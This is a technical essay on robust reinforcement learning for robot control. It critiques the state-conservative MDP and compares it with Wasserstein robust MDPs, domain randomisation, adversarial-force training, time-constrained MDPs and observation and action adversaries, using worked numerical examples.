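Kuang and colleagues build a new decision problem on this choice, the state-conservative MDP (SC-MDP). Its objective is

E[min over s₀′ in B_ε(s₀) of E[r(s₀′, a₀) + γ E[min over s₁′ in B_ε(s₁) of E[r(s₁′, a₁) + … ]]]].

The initial distribution gives s₀, and the adversary moves it to the worst state s₀′ in the ε-ball around it. The policy then chooses a₀ for s₀′, and the reward is r(s₀′, a₀). The nominal kernel produces s₁ from s₀′ and a₀, the adversary moves s₁ to s₁′, and so on. Each move changes the actual state, so ten moves in the same direction can take the hopper much further than ε from its nominal path. At ε = 0 the objective is the ordinary expected return.

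The corresponding action value is the fixed point of the operator

(𝕋Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[min over s′ in B_ε(s̃) of V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions that π takes at s′. The nominal kernel still produces s̃, so an agent can estimate the target from ordinary experience, without a simulator that can change masses or friction.

Repeated updates converge because 𝕋 is a contraction, by the same argument as for the robust Bellman operator, with the worst state in a ball in place of the worst distribution. If Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most D for every state and action, the lowest values in any ball also differ by at most D, and the discount factor multiplies this difference, so

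|(𝕋Q₁)(s, a) − (𝕋Q₂)(s, a)| ≤ γD.

The printed proof keeps γ until its second-last step and then drops it, ending with D instead of γD. The resulting inequality is true but too weak to guarantee convergence, because an update that adds 1 to every value also satisfies it and never converges when repeated. Hou and colleagues correctly prove the contraction for their own operator by observing that adding a constant C to every next-state value raises the update by γC. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 exact updates to guarantee a hundredfold reduction of the initial error.

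Evaluating a policy therefore means applying 𝕋 until the values converge. The improvement step has a more serious error. At each state s, Kuang and colleagues choose the single distribution over actions that has the highest worst-case Q over the whole ball around s, but the operator lets the agent choose its action after it sees the shifted state. Because of this mismatch, the new policy can be worse than the old one.

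For example, let ε = 0.05 and consider three states on a line, with no other states near them. In each of the three, either action gives a reward and ends the episode.

| State | Reward for action L | Reward for action R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 6 |

The old policy takes L at 0.04 and R at 0.08. The ball around 0.04 contains all three states. Across them, L can yield as little as 0, while R always yields at least 6, and no mixture of the two has a higher minimum. The new policy therefore takes R at 0.04. Suppose that an earlier action gives no reward and always leads to state 0. The ball around 0 contains 0 and 0.04, so this action was worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 under the old policy. Under the new policy, the adversary can move the agent to 0.04, where it now earns only 6. The action's value therefore falls to 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, which contradicts the proposition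 that no action value falls.

The ordinary greedy step avoids the problem. If the new policy takes the action with the highest old Q in each state, its average of the old Q is at least as high as the old policy's in every state, so its minimum over every ball is also at least as high. One update with the new policy therefore cannot lower the old values, and neither can further updates. In the example, the greedy policy still takes L at 0.04. The practical algorithm's actor averages Q over the policy's actions at the shifted state, as the operator does, so this error in the theory does not affect its objective.

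### A separate budget for every sample

The SC-MDP differs from the robust MDP even when V is convex. In the original dual, a single multiplier λ applies to all the next states that can follow s and a, and they share one perturbation budget. Kuang and colleagues move the maximum over λ inside the average, which gives each next state its own multiplier and its own budget. This can only raise the value, because an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. The SC-MDP's adversary is therefore milder, since it cannot perturb some samples less in order to perturb others more.

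*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the shared budget, which limits the average transport cost. Within that limit, it looks for a function g that moves each sampled next state s̃ to a new state g(s̃) so that the average of V(g(s̃)) is as low as possible.

The separate balls also correspond to a Wasserstein set, that of order infinity. This distance is the length of the longest move in a transport plan, for the plan that keeps the longest move as short as possible. If q is within ε of P₀ in this sense, a plan exists that moves no mass further than ε, except possibly a part with probability zero. The mass that starts at s̃ then ends inside the ball around s̃, so the expected value under q is at least

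E[min over s′ in B_ε(s̃) of V(s′)].

The adversary can reach this bound by sending every s̃ to the worst state in its ball, because the resulting distribution is also in the set. (If V has no minimum on some ball, the adversary can still get arbitrarily close to the bound.) The bound is the same expression that appears in 𝕋, so the SC-MDP's operator is the robust Bellman operator for an order-infinity Wasserstein set.

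This set lies inside the set of the same radius for every finite order p, because if no move is longer than ε, the average of distanceᵖ is at most εᵖ. The finite-order set can be larger, since it also allows a few moves much longer than ε if the rest are short enough. The SC-MDP is therefore never more pessimistic than a Wasserstein robust MDP of the same radius, and it can be much less pessimistic.

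Suppose the next state is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, and let ε = 0.1. Let the value function V be convex, with V(0) = 10, a slope of 10 up to state 0.5 and a slope of 30 from there to state 1, so that V(1) = 30. The nominal average of V is 20.

| Uncertainty set | Distance moved from 0 | Distance moved from 1 | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 17.0 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 17.8 |
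| State ball (order infinity) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18.0 |

Under order 1, the adversary uses the whole budget to move the sample on the steeper side. Under order 2, it moves both samples in proportion to their slopes, with a Lagrange multiplier of about 112. With the state ball, it moves both samples the full 0.1. The loss is ε times an average of the slopes 10 and 30, namely the maximum for order 1, the root mean square for order 2 and the plain mean for the state ball. Splitting a sample between two places doesn't help the adversary because V is convex, so the losses differ only because of how the budget can be shared between the samples.

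### A cliff near a certain outcome

The two problems can differ even when the nominal next state is certain, so that there is no budget to share between samples. Suppose the nominal next state is 0, V(s) is 10 for s < 1 and 0 for s ≥ 1, and ε = 0.05.

The state ball runs from −0.05 to 0.05. V is 10 everywhere in it, so the worst value is 10.

An order-1 adversary can move probability m from s = 0 to the edge of the cliff at s = 1, which uses m × 1 of its budget. With a budget of 0.05, it can move at most m = 0.05, which lowers the expected value from 10 to 9.5. The dual gives the same value. For a multiplier λ, the inner minimum is min(10, λ), where 10 corresponds to staying at 0 and λ to moving to 1. The dual objective, min(10, λ) − 0.05λ, is largest at λ = 10, where it equals 9.5.

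For order 2, the move uses m × 1² of a budget of 0.05² = 0.0025, so m is at most 0.0025 and the worst value is 9.975. At order p, the worst value is 10(1 − 0.05ᵖ), which approaches 10, the worst value for the state ball, as p grows. Using ε instead of ε² in the order-2 formula would give 9.5 and overstate the loss twentyfold.

The convexity assumption fails in the cliff example. For order 1, the single-sample dual gives 9.5, but the ball that should replace it gives 10. The worst transition law leaves 95% of the probability at 0 and sends 5% over the edge, which no single shifted state can represent.

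The theorem that Queeney and colleagues prove for their function g also fails in this example, even though all its assumptions hold if the state space is, say, the interval from −1 to 2. The function has to send 0 to a single place, and every place within the budget has a value of 10, but the true worst case is 9.5. The problem disappears when the next state has a continuous distribution, since g can then send a slice with 5% of the probability over the edge and leave the rest alone. The problem is small when the distribution consists of many equally weighted samples. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) shows that, under suitable conditions, some worst-case distribution moves every sample whole except at most one, which it splits between two points. With a thousand samples, the split sample carries a thousandth of the probability,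 but it carries all of it when there is a single certain next state, as there always is in a simulator without random noise.

On an unbounded state space, the split can become so extreme that no worst-case distribution exists. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, gives an example with an uncertainty set centred on a distribution that gives one outcome probability 1. The adversary can always do slightly better by moving a smaller probability further away. A continuous V always has a worst state in a closed and bounded state ball.

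The two problems coincide when both the nominal and the perturbed transitions must be deterministic. A deterministic nominal kernel alone is not enough, as the cliff example shows. The Wasserstein distance of any order between two deterministic outcomes is the distance between the states, so the adversary can choose exactly the states in the ball. Kuang and colleagues state this equivalence for deterministic transitions. Their objective also perturbs the initial state, which the robust MDP does not, so strictly only the action values agree. In an appendix they acknowledge that the equivalence need not hold for stochastic transitions, because a distribution close to a deterministic outcome can still give a small probability to states far away.

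A 5% gap in one update can become very large over a long run. Suppose a hopper never falls in training, earns 1 per step, and always lands 1 unit from the nearest fallen state. With γ = 0.99, its nominal value is 100. The SC-MDP also gives 100, because the state ball of radius 0.05 never reaches a fallen state. An order-1 adversary can make the hopper fall with probability 0.05 at every step, which reduces the value to 16.8. At order 2, the probability is 0.0025 and the value is 80.2.

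The most useful of these figures depends on the changes the designer expects. Giving the robot a heavier torso in a deterministic simulator leaves the transition kernel deterministic, so an adversary that adds random falls prepares the policy for something that won't happen. The order-1 adversary is a much closer match for a patch of oil that the robot occasionally steps on.

An uncertainty set can include both kinds of change. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of worst-case methods, covers balls in the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. In a ball of radius r, all the probability may move by up to r, and a share of at most r may move any distance. In the cliff example with r = 0.05, the adversary moves 5% of the probability over the edge, and the worst value is again 9.5. The distance to the edge doesn't affect this result as long as it is more than 0.05.

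### How much value the shifts can remove

If the value function is Lipschitz continuous, a simple bound limits how much the shifts can reduce the policy's value. Let V be the policy's value under the nominal kernel, with Lipschitz constant L, and let V_ε be its value in the SC-MDP when starting from a given, unshifted state. Let Δ be the largest amount by which V exceeds V_ε in any state.

Moving s̃ to a state s′ in its ball lowers V by at most Lε, and V_ε(s′) is at most Δ below V(s′). The lowest V_ε in the ball is therefore at least V(s̃) − Lε − Δ. One step back in time, the discount factor multiplies the difference, which gives Δ ≤ γ(Lε + Δ), and so

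Δ ≤ γLε/(1 − γ).

The same bound holds for the robust value under a Wasserstein set of order 1 or higher. The average move in such a set is at most ε, so the expected value of V falls by at most Lε per step. Since the robust value under a finite order lies below V_ε, and V_ε lies below V, the bound also limits the gap between the robust value and V_ε. If Lε/(1 − γ) is small, replacing the robust MDP with the SC-MDP changes the value little.

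With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If ε = 0.005 and L = 20, each shift removes at most 0.1, and the total is at most 9.9. If L is instead 500, as for the hopper that lost a value of 50 over a small tilt, a single shift can remove 2.5 and the bound is 247.5, about five times the value at stake. That bound is too loose to be useful, even though V may be nearly flat in most of the states the hopper visits. Lowering γ to 0.9 cuts the factor to 9, but the agent then gives much less weight to distant rewards.

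No smaller bound holds for every task. Suppose the state is a position on an unbounded line, the reward equals the position, and the position never changes under the nominal kernel. Then V(s) = s/(1 − γ), so L = 100 for γ = 0.99. If the adversary lowers the position by 0.005 at every step, the reward after t steps is 0.005t lower than under the nominal kernel. The discounted sum of these losses is 49.5, which equals the bound. The loss is smaller in most tasks because a good policy corrects disturbances before they build up.

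A finite L may not exist, as in Wang and Blanchet's example, where the state doubles at every step and the value function is √x. A Wasserstein adversary of finite order removes the infinite slope at 0, but a state ball of radius ε only moves it to ε. The adversary in this case shifts the next state from 2x to 2x − ε. A state at exactly ε then stays there forever and earns no reward. A state just above ε doubles its distance from ε at every step, so it eventually reaches the upper half, where the rewards are. The value just above ε rises at least in proportion to √(x − ε), which has infinite slope at ε.

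This agrees with Wang and Blanchet's bound on the Lipschitz constant, which contains the factor p × 2ᵖ⁻¹ and so grows without limit as the order p increases. A neural-network critic trained on state-ball targets may therefore still have to fit slopes that a finite-order adversary would have smoothed out.

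## What a fixed ball of states omits about changed physics

The state ball has the same radius and shape in every state and for every action. But a heavier torso or a slippery floor moves the next state by an amount that depends on what the robot is doing. To compare the two, write the dynamics as

s′ = f(s, a, θ),

where θ lists the uncertain physical parameters, such as mass and friction. If the simulator also draws random noise, the comparison holds for each value of the noise.

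### From a wrong parameter to a shifted state

Let θ₀ be the parameters used in training and θ₀ + δ the true ones, with an error δ of size at most ρ. Let J(s, a) be the matrix of derivatives ∂f/∂θ at θ₀, with a row for each state coordinate and a column for each parameter. For small errors,

f(s, a, θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(s, a, θ₀) + J(s, a) δ.

The possible shifts of the next state are therefore the vectors Jδ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. They form a set that changes with the state and the action, because J does. A shift of Jδ changes the value by about ∇V · Jδ, which equals (Jᵀ∇V) · δ. The worst error lowers the value by

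ρ ‖J(s, a)ᵀ ∇V(s′)‖*,

where the dual norm belongs to the norm that limits δ. This penalty takes the place of ε‖∇V‖₁. Its radius ρ has a physical meaning, such as a quarter of the robot's mass.

Suppose an agent pushes an object of mass 1 along a frictionless track with a force of 2 for a time step of 0.05. The push adds 2 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.10 to the velocity. If the mass is 1.25 instead, the push adds only 0.08, so the next velocity changes by −0.02. The derivative of the gain with respect to mass is −0.1 at mass 1, so the linear estimate of this change is −0.1 × 0.25 = −0.025. The estimate overstates the change because the gain is proportional to 1/mass, which flattens as the mass grows. For a lighter object, the estimate understates it. A mass of 0.75 changes the velocity by +0.033, while the linear estimate is +0.025.

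Suppose the simulator updates the velocity first and then moves the object at the new velocity. The position shift is then 0.05 times the velocity shift, or −0.001 for the heavier object. Let V rise by 3 per unit of position and 4 per unit of velocity, and let ε = 0.02, so that the ball just contains the actual shift at a force of 2.

| Force | Actual velocity shift at mass 1.25 | Linear estimate | Actual loss of value | Penalty from the parameter error | Penalty from the fixed ball |
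|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.025 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.166 | 0.208 | 0.14 |

With no force, the mass has no effect, so the fixed ball is larger than necessary. At a force of 4 the ball is too small, because the true next state lies outside it. Similarly, friction has no effect while the hopper is in the air but a large effect when its foot lands.

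The fixed ball also gives the agent no reason to use less force. Under the parameter penalty, a smaller force reduces the effect of an error in the mass. With the ball, the agent can reduce its penalty only by moving toward regions where V is flatter.

The appropriate radius also depends on the length of the time step. If the simulator halves its time step, a wrong mass shifts the velocity half as much per step over twice as many steps, so the drift per second stays the same. A ball of unchanged radius would allow twice as much drift per second.

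### Shifts that no parameter can produce

A single wrong parameter moves the next state along a line. For the object on the track, position and velocity always shift in the ratio 0.05 to 1. With three uncertain parameters, the linearised shifts of the hopper's 11 state coordinates span at most three dimensions. A ball in the maximum norm instead lets all 11 coordinates shift independently, each in its worst direction.

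This makes the ball too conservative wherever it is large enough to contain the real shifts. Of the 0.14 in the table, 0.06 comes from moving the position by 0.02. An error in the mass could move the position that far only if it also shifted the velocity by 0.4. But at a force of 2, even an infinite mass would reduce the velocity by only 0.1.

Some states in the ball may be impossible under any physics, such as a foot inside the floor or a joint bent past its stop. These states also make the policy cautious about events that cannot happen. The critic has no training data from them, so the lowest value in the ball may come from an extrapolation error.

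Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar difficulty when they used a neural network to represent the worst transition law. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the network produced transitions that changed the pole's angle without changing its angular velocity. The problem was more apparent in higher-dimensional tasks. They switched to an adversary that changes the simulator's parameters, which keeps every transition physically valid and leaves fewer numbers to search over.

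### A wrong mass stays wrong

A robot that is too heavy stays too heavy for the whole run, but the SC-MDP's adversary chooses a new state shift at every step, and those shifts need not correspond to any one mass.

Suppose the agent pushes the object from rest with a force of 2 for ten steps and then with −2 for ten steps. Any constant mass brings it back to rest, though with a mass of 1.25 it travels 20% less far than with a mass of 1. An adversary that can change the mass at every step would set it to 1.25 while the object speeds up and 0.75 while it brakes, giving a final velocity of 0.80 − 1.33 = −0.53. With a ball of radius 0.02, the adversary can subtract 0.02 from the velocity at each of the twenty steps and reach −0.40.

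Ignoring persistence can only make the ball too conservative, because an adversary that can choose a different error at each step can also repeat the same one. If a constant error does the most damage, the adversary will choose it at every step.

The worst kernel in a rectangular set can be stationary, meaning that the adversary makes the same choice whenever the same state and action recur. The mass can still change during a run. For example, the adversary follows a stationary rule if it chooses a large mass when the force is positive and a small one when it is negative.

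The ball of states also leaves out the agent's opportunity to adapt to a persistent change in physics. If the mass stays constant, an agent whose policy has memory can infer it from a few steps of motion and adjust its forces.

### Randomising the physics

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new parameter θ at the start of each training episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent learns the policy with the highest expected return over these draws.

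In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each link (from a quarter to four times its default) and the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5). Most stayed fixed throughout an episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions varied at every step. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

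| Policy | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 0% | 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 67% | 12 |
| Randomisation, last 8 states and actions as input | 70% | 20 |
| Randomisation, recurrent memory | 89% | 28 |

Randomisation clearly helped. The advantage of memory is less certain, since the gap between 67% and 89% could be chance with so few trials. But the recurrent policy also did best in simulation, and it still succeeded in 91% of trials when the team stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed its contact with the table.

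Choosing what to randomise takes knowledge of the task. When Peng and colleagues stopped randomising the puck's friction, success on the real arm fell to 48%. It fell to 64% when they fixed the link masses instead, to 29% with a fixed time between actions and to 25% without sensor noise. A designer thinking only of errors in mass and friction could easily leave out action timing and sensor noise.

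*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that overly broad randomisation ranges make the policy act conservatively even on the nominal robot. It recommends measuring the important parameters first, then randomising over what remains uncertain, with plausible dependencies between parameters. A rectangular uncertainty set or a ball in the maximum norm cannot express such dependencies.

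Domain randomisation optimises an average, so it may choose a policy that does badly in the worst settings. In the hopper example, half of the training episodes might use the nominal physics, while the other half lower the chance of staying upright by 0.04 for the fast gait and 0.01 for the careful one. The fast gait averages 33.5 and the careful one 29.3, so domain randomisation picks the fast gait. In the episodes with altered physics, however, the fast gait's value is 16.8, compared with 23.5 for the careful gait. Rajeswaran and colleagues reduce this problem by training only on the sampled runs with the lowest returns.

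According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the performance lost between simulator and reality under domain randomisation require at least a finite set of actions, so they do not apply to policies that output continuous motor torques.

### An adversary that applies forces

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) avoids listing parameters by treating every modelling error as an extra force. This is exact for the object on the track. A force of 2 accelerates a mass of 1.25 at 1.6, and the same force accelerates a mass of 1 at 1.6 if an extra force of −0.4 also acts on it. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, derive the general version for jointed robots by gathering every term that a changed parameter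 alters into a single extra joint torque that depends on the robot's state.

In RARL, a second neural network, the adversary, learns to apply forces at points the designer selects, such as the hopper's foot. Its reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between the two, holding one fixed while the other learns. The maximum force sets how robust the agent must become, much as ε does for the ball. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* notes that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can prevent the agent from achieving the task.

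The forces act through the simulator's physics, so they move the coordinates together and, unlike the ball, do not place the robot in impossible states. But their size need not depend on the agent's action. An adversary with a limit of 0.4 can imitate the heavier mass when the agent applies a force of 2, but it can also push with 0.4 when the agent applies no force. Like the ball, this limit is too cautious when the agent applies no force and too lax when it applies more than 2.

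The learned forces also changed over time. While the hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the friction. No single change of mass or friction would produce both effects.

RARL policies nevertheless kept more of their reward than ordinary ones when the torso mass or friction changed. On unchanged physics, the best RARL hopper policy scored slightly less than ordinary training (3,590 against 3,614), and on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, RARL scored higher (5,444 against 5,093). RARL was compared with only one ordinary algorithm and no other robust method.

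Wang and Blanchet analyse an adversary that changes the distribution of the noise w in s′ = f(s, a, w). If w is a fluctuation in motor strength, for example, the shift in s′ is proportional to the force, so it is zero when the force is zero. They show that the robust value function is Lipschitz in this case too, under suitable conditions. The adversary still chooses a new distribution at every step.

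Cha and colleagues make the forces persistent by drawing random weights for a small neural network at the start of each episode and keeping them until the episode ends. The network turns the robot's state into extra joint torques, so the policy must cope with many different but consistent errors. A network can imitate effects that a simulator's own parameters may not cover, such as complicated friction inside a gearbox. They report that this outperformed existing methods on a 180 cm tall humanoid robot, in simulation and on the real machine. However, the torques are random, so the method does not specifically train the policy against the worst ones.

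### Limiting how fast the physics can change

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) keeps a worst-case adversary but limits how fast it can change the physics. The adversary chooses a parameter vector ψ, such as the mass and rod length of a pendulum, and may change it by at most L per step. With L = 0, the physics stays constant. A small L suits gradual wear, and a large L lets the adversary choose ψ afresh at every step.

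The worst case now depends on the current parameters as well as the state, because they limit what the adversary can do next. The value function therefore becomes V(s, ψ), with the update

V(s, ψ) ← max over π of min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of E[r(s, a) + γ V(s′, ψ + b)],

where the policy π chooses a, and s′ follows from s and a under the parameters ψ + b. This update is a contraction, but it requires an agent that can see ψ. A real robot usually can't. Without that information, the problem becomes partially observable, and neither convergence nor an optimal policy based on the current state alone is guaranteed.

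Zouitine and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated robots with three uncertain parameters each. They scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set L = 0.001, so crossing the full range takes at least 1,000 steps. They also scaled the scores so that TD3 without robust training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. M2TD3 is a robust algorithm that trains against the worst parameters without limiting how fast they change. TC-M2TD3 adds that limit, and the version shown here does not receive ψ as an input.

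| Method | Worst slowly changing parameters | Worst constant parameters | Average over constant parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

A score of 2.90 means 2.9 times M2TD3's improvement over TD3, not 2.9 times its return. The limit on change greatly raised average performance without lowering the overall score for the worst constant parameters. The worst-case comparison is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs and tasks. On the four-legged Ant, TC-M2TD3 scored −0.06 in the worst constant case, compared with 1.00 for M2TD3.

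The gain seems to come more from the slower adversary than from the extra information. When M2TD3 was given ψ but still trained against abrupt changes, it scored only 1.39 against slowly changing parameters. RARL's negative average supports the concern about excessive caution, although these tests used a different base algorithm from the original RARL experiments.

Zouitine and colleagues also argue that, under rectangularity, the limit on change does not exclude the solutions of the original robust MDP, because a stationary adversary is already among the worst. This does not follow, because the stationary rule that switches the object on the track from heavy to light changes its mass by 0.5 in one step, which a small L forbids.

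### Sharing one budget across states

The coupled sets of Kumar and colleagues, in which one budget covers the whole kernel, address a different kind of excess. As in the rectangular balls, the worst kernel is a rank-one change of the nominal one:

P₀ − b kᵀ,

where b(s, a) is the share of the budget spent on each state-action pair, and k is a single pattern of probability moved between next states. The entries of k sum to zero.

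In Kumar and colleagues' 2025 paper, the return under such a kernel is

J₀ − γ (k · v)(d · b) / (1 + γ k · v_b).

Here J₀ is the nominal return and v is the nominal value function. The vector d gives the discounted number of visits to each state and action, so d · b is large when the adversary uses its budget on states and actions the policy visits often. k · v measures how much value the pattern removes. v_b is the value function the policy would have if b were the reward, and the denominator corrects for how each change alters later visits.

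We can check the formula on the two-state hopper. If k takes ½ from upright and adds ½ to fallen, a budget of 0.08 on the upright state lowers the chance of staying upright by 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95. With J₀ = 50.25, the other terms are k · v = 25.13, d · b = 4.02 and k · v_b = 2.01. The formula gives 50.25 − 33.44 = 16.81, which matches the value found earlier for a probability of 0.95.

Even with a shared budget, the adversary can treat acceleration and braking differently, so its choice need not correspond to a constant mass.

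Coupling also affects which policies to consider. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that memoryless policies may not be optimal when the set is not rectangular, and that confidence regions estimated from data are naturally non-rectangular. The difficulty therefore arises even when the designer has no particular physical parameter in mind.

### When nobody can list the parameters

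Most of these alternatives require something the designer may not have. Domain randomisation needs a list of parameters, a range for each and a simulator that can vary them. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a robot simulation framework, lists the ability to change parameters during training as a key requirement. RARL needs a simulator that can apply extra forces and a designer who knows where to apply them. The penalty ρ‖Jᵀ∇V‖* needs J, and estimating J takes an extra simulator step per parameter.

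Kuang and colleagues make this their main argument for the state ball, which needs only stored transitions and a critic. They give wear and aerodynamic effects as examples of changes that can be intractable to simulate. Peng and colleagues' results add some support, since leaving one item off the list could lower success from 89% to 25%.

The ball can also give a guarantee that does not depend on the cause of the error. If the changed physics never moves the next state by more than ε, the true next state always lies in the ball, so the policy's true return after any first action is at least its SC-MDP value. For the object on the track, a mass of 1.25 shifts the velocity by 0.01 times the force, so ε = 0.02 covers forces up to 2, while ε = 0.005 covers forces only up to 0.5. The designer still has to choose the radius and the scale of each coordinate, which requires some idea of how large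 the shifts might be.

A designer who knows some of the parameters can combine the two approaches. Suppose the total shift is Jδ + e, where δ is the error in the listed parameters and e is an unexplained remainder of at most ε in each coordinate. The adversary can choose the two parts independently, so the linear penalties add:

ρ ‖Jᵀ∇V‖* + ε ‖∇V‖₁.

With a force of 2 and a remainder of 0.005, the penalty for the object on the track is 0.104 + 0.035 = 0.139, almost the same as the fixed ball's 0.14. But the object's penalty drops to 0.035 with no force and rises to 0.243 at a force of 4.

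## A changed state, a misread state and an altered action

With the state ball, the adversary actually moves the robot, and the robot sees its new state before it acts. Other robust methods use adversaries that falsify the robot's sensor readings or tamper with its motor commands. The three kinds of adversary have similar formulas, and at least one recent study uses one in place of another, but each prepares a policy for a different kind of failure.

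### Three one-step updates

Let s̃ be the next state under the nominal kernel. In the SC-MDP, the adversary moves the agent to a state x near s̃, and the agent chooses its next action b there:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[min over x in B_ε(s̃) of Σ_b π(b | x) Q(x, b)].

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) for faulty or hacked sensors. The agent reads x and acts on that reading, but it is still in s̃:

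Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[min over x in B_ε(s̃) of Σ_b π(b | x) Q(s̃, b)].

The two updates differ only in the state inside the last Q. A misreading can hurt the agent only by changing its action. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) points out that the misreadings and the policy merge into one new policy, which takes each action with its average probability over the possible readings. The transition kernel stays the same, so this adversary cannot represent a heavier torso. Zhang and colleagues consider the robust MDP better suited to changes in mass or length.

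Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary alter the action. In their probabilistic version, it takes over with probability α and picks the worst action c:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[(1 − α) Σ_b π(b | s̃) Q(s̃, b) + α min over c of Q(s̃, c)].

In their noisy version, the robot carries out a blend of both actions, (1 − α)b + αc, at every step.

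Suppose a cart is either far from a ledge or near it, and the two positions are within ε of each other. The cart takes one more action before the episode ends.

| Position | Reward for braking | Reward for coasting |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 6 | 10 |
| Near | 4 | 0 |

The policy coasts when it reads "far" and brakes when it reads "near". The last column below uses the probabilistic version with α = 0.1.

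| Nominal position | Nominal value | Worst moved state | Worst misreading | Worst altered action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Near | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |

At the far position, moving the cart does more harm than misreading its position, because a misreading only makes it brake too early. At the near position, moving the cart would only help, but a misreading sends it over the ledge. Neither worst-case value is always lower than the other, so guarding against one kind of perturbation does not guard against the other.

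Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state. In the cart example, the adversary can swap the readings, so the agent gains nothing by using them and can simply coast with a fixed probability p. The value of this policy is 6 + 4p at the far position and 4 − 4p at the near one, so changing p to raise one value lowers the other. With probabilistic action changes, by contrast, Tessler and colleagues proved that a deterministic optimal policy exists, but in the noisy version the agent may have to randomise.

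### Altered actions and changed mass

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to sudden pushes and the noisy version to a constant disturbing force, such as extra weight. For the object on the track, the second comparison can be exact. Pushing a mass of 1.25 with force f has the same effect as pushing a mass of 1 with 0.8f, which the noisy adversary with α = 0.2 produces by always choosing c = 0. To imitate a lighter object with a mass of 0.75, the adversary has to choose c = 2.67f, which is possible only while the agent uses less than about 38% of its maximum force.

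Like the adversary in RARL, the noisy adversary can apply force when the agent applies none. But it cannot create effects that the motors cannot produce, such as a foot sliding on a wet floor.

The probabilistic version is a special case of the robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. It resembles R-contamination, except that the adversary can reach only next states that some action would produce. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes it as closely related to total variation sets. The designer chooses only α and does not need to list physical parameters.

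Tessler and colleagues trained both versions with DDPG, a forerunner of TD3, and tested the policies on masses not used in training. Both versions beat ordinary DDPG in most tasks. On an inverted pendulum, the probabilistic version did worse, perhaps because an adversary with α = 0.1 is too strong for a balancing task or because the settings came from the hopper. The gains also appeared without any disturbance, so better exploration may partly explain them. On the hopper, the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without the usual exploration noise, but it lost its advantage when the adversary did not interfere during data collection.

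### What each adversary smooths

The difference between the adversaries also appears in the gradients. For a deterministic policy b = μ(s), the value is V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)), and the chain rule gives

∇V = ∇ₛQ + Mᵀ∇ₐQ.

Here ∇ₛQ and ∇ₐQ are the gradients of Q with respect to the state and the action, and M is the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to the state. A small move δ changes the value by ∇V · δ, which includes both terms. A misreading of the same size changes the action by Mδ but leaves the robot in place, so only the second term contributes to the change in value. In the noisy version, an altered action changes the value by about α∇ₐQ · (c − b).

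Training against changed states favours a value function that varies little with the state. Training against misread states favours an action distribution that varies little with the policy's input, at least where the choice of action matters. Training against altered actions favours a Q-function that varies little with the action.

If μ(s) is the best action and lies inside the motor limits, ∇ₐQ is zero there. To first order, slightly misreading the state or slightly altering the action then doesn't reduce the value, but a change to the state itself can still reduce it by about ε‖∇ₛQ‖₁.

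Zhang and colleagues protect against misreadings by penalising changes in the policy. For PPO, a widely used algorithm whose policy draws actions from a normal distribution, the penalty in each state is

½ max over x in B_ε(s) of (μ(x) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ(s)),

where μ is now the mean action and Σ its covariance. This is the largest KL divergence between the action distributions for the true reading and a false one. Plain gradient ascent from x = s fails to find the maximum, because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or compute an upper bound on how far the network's output can move.

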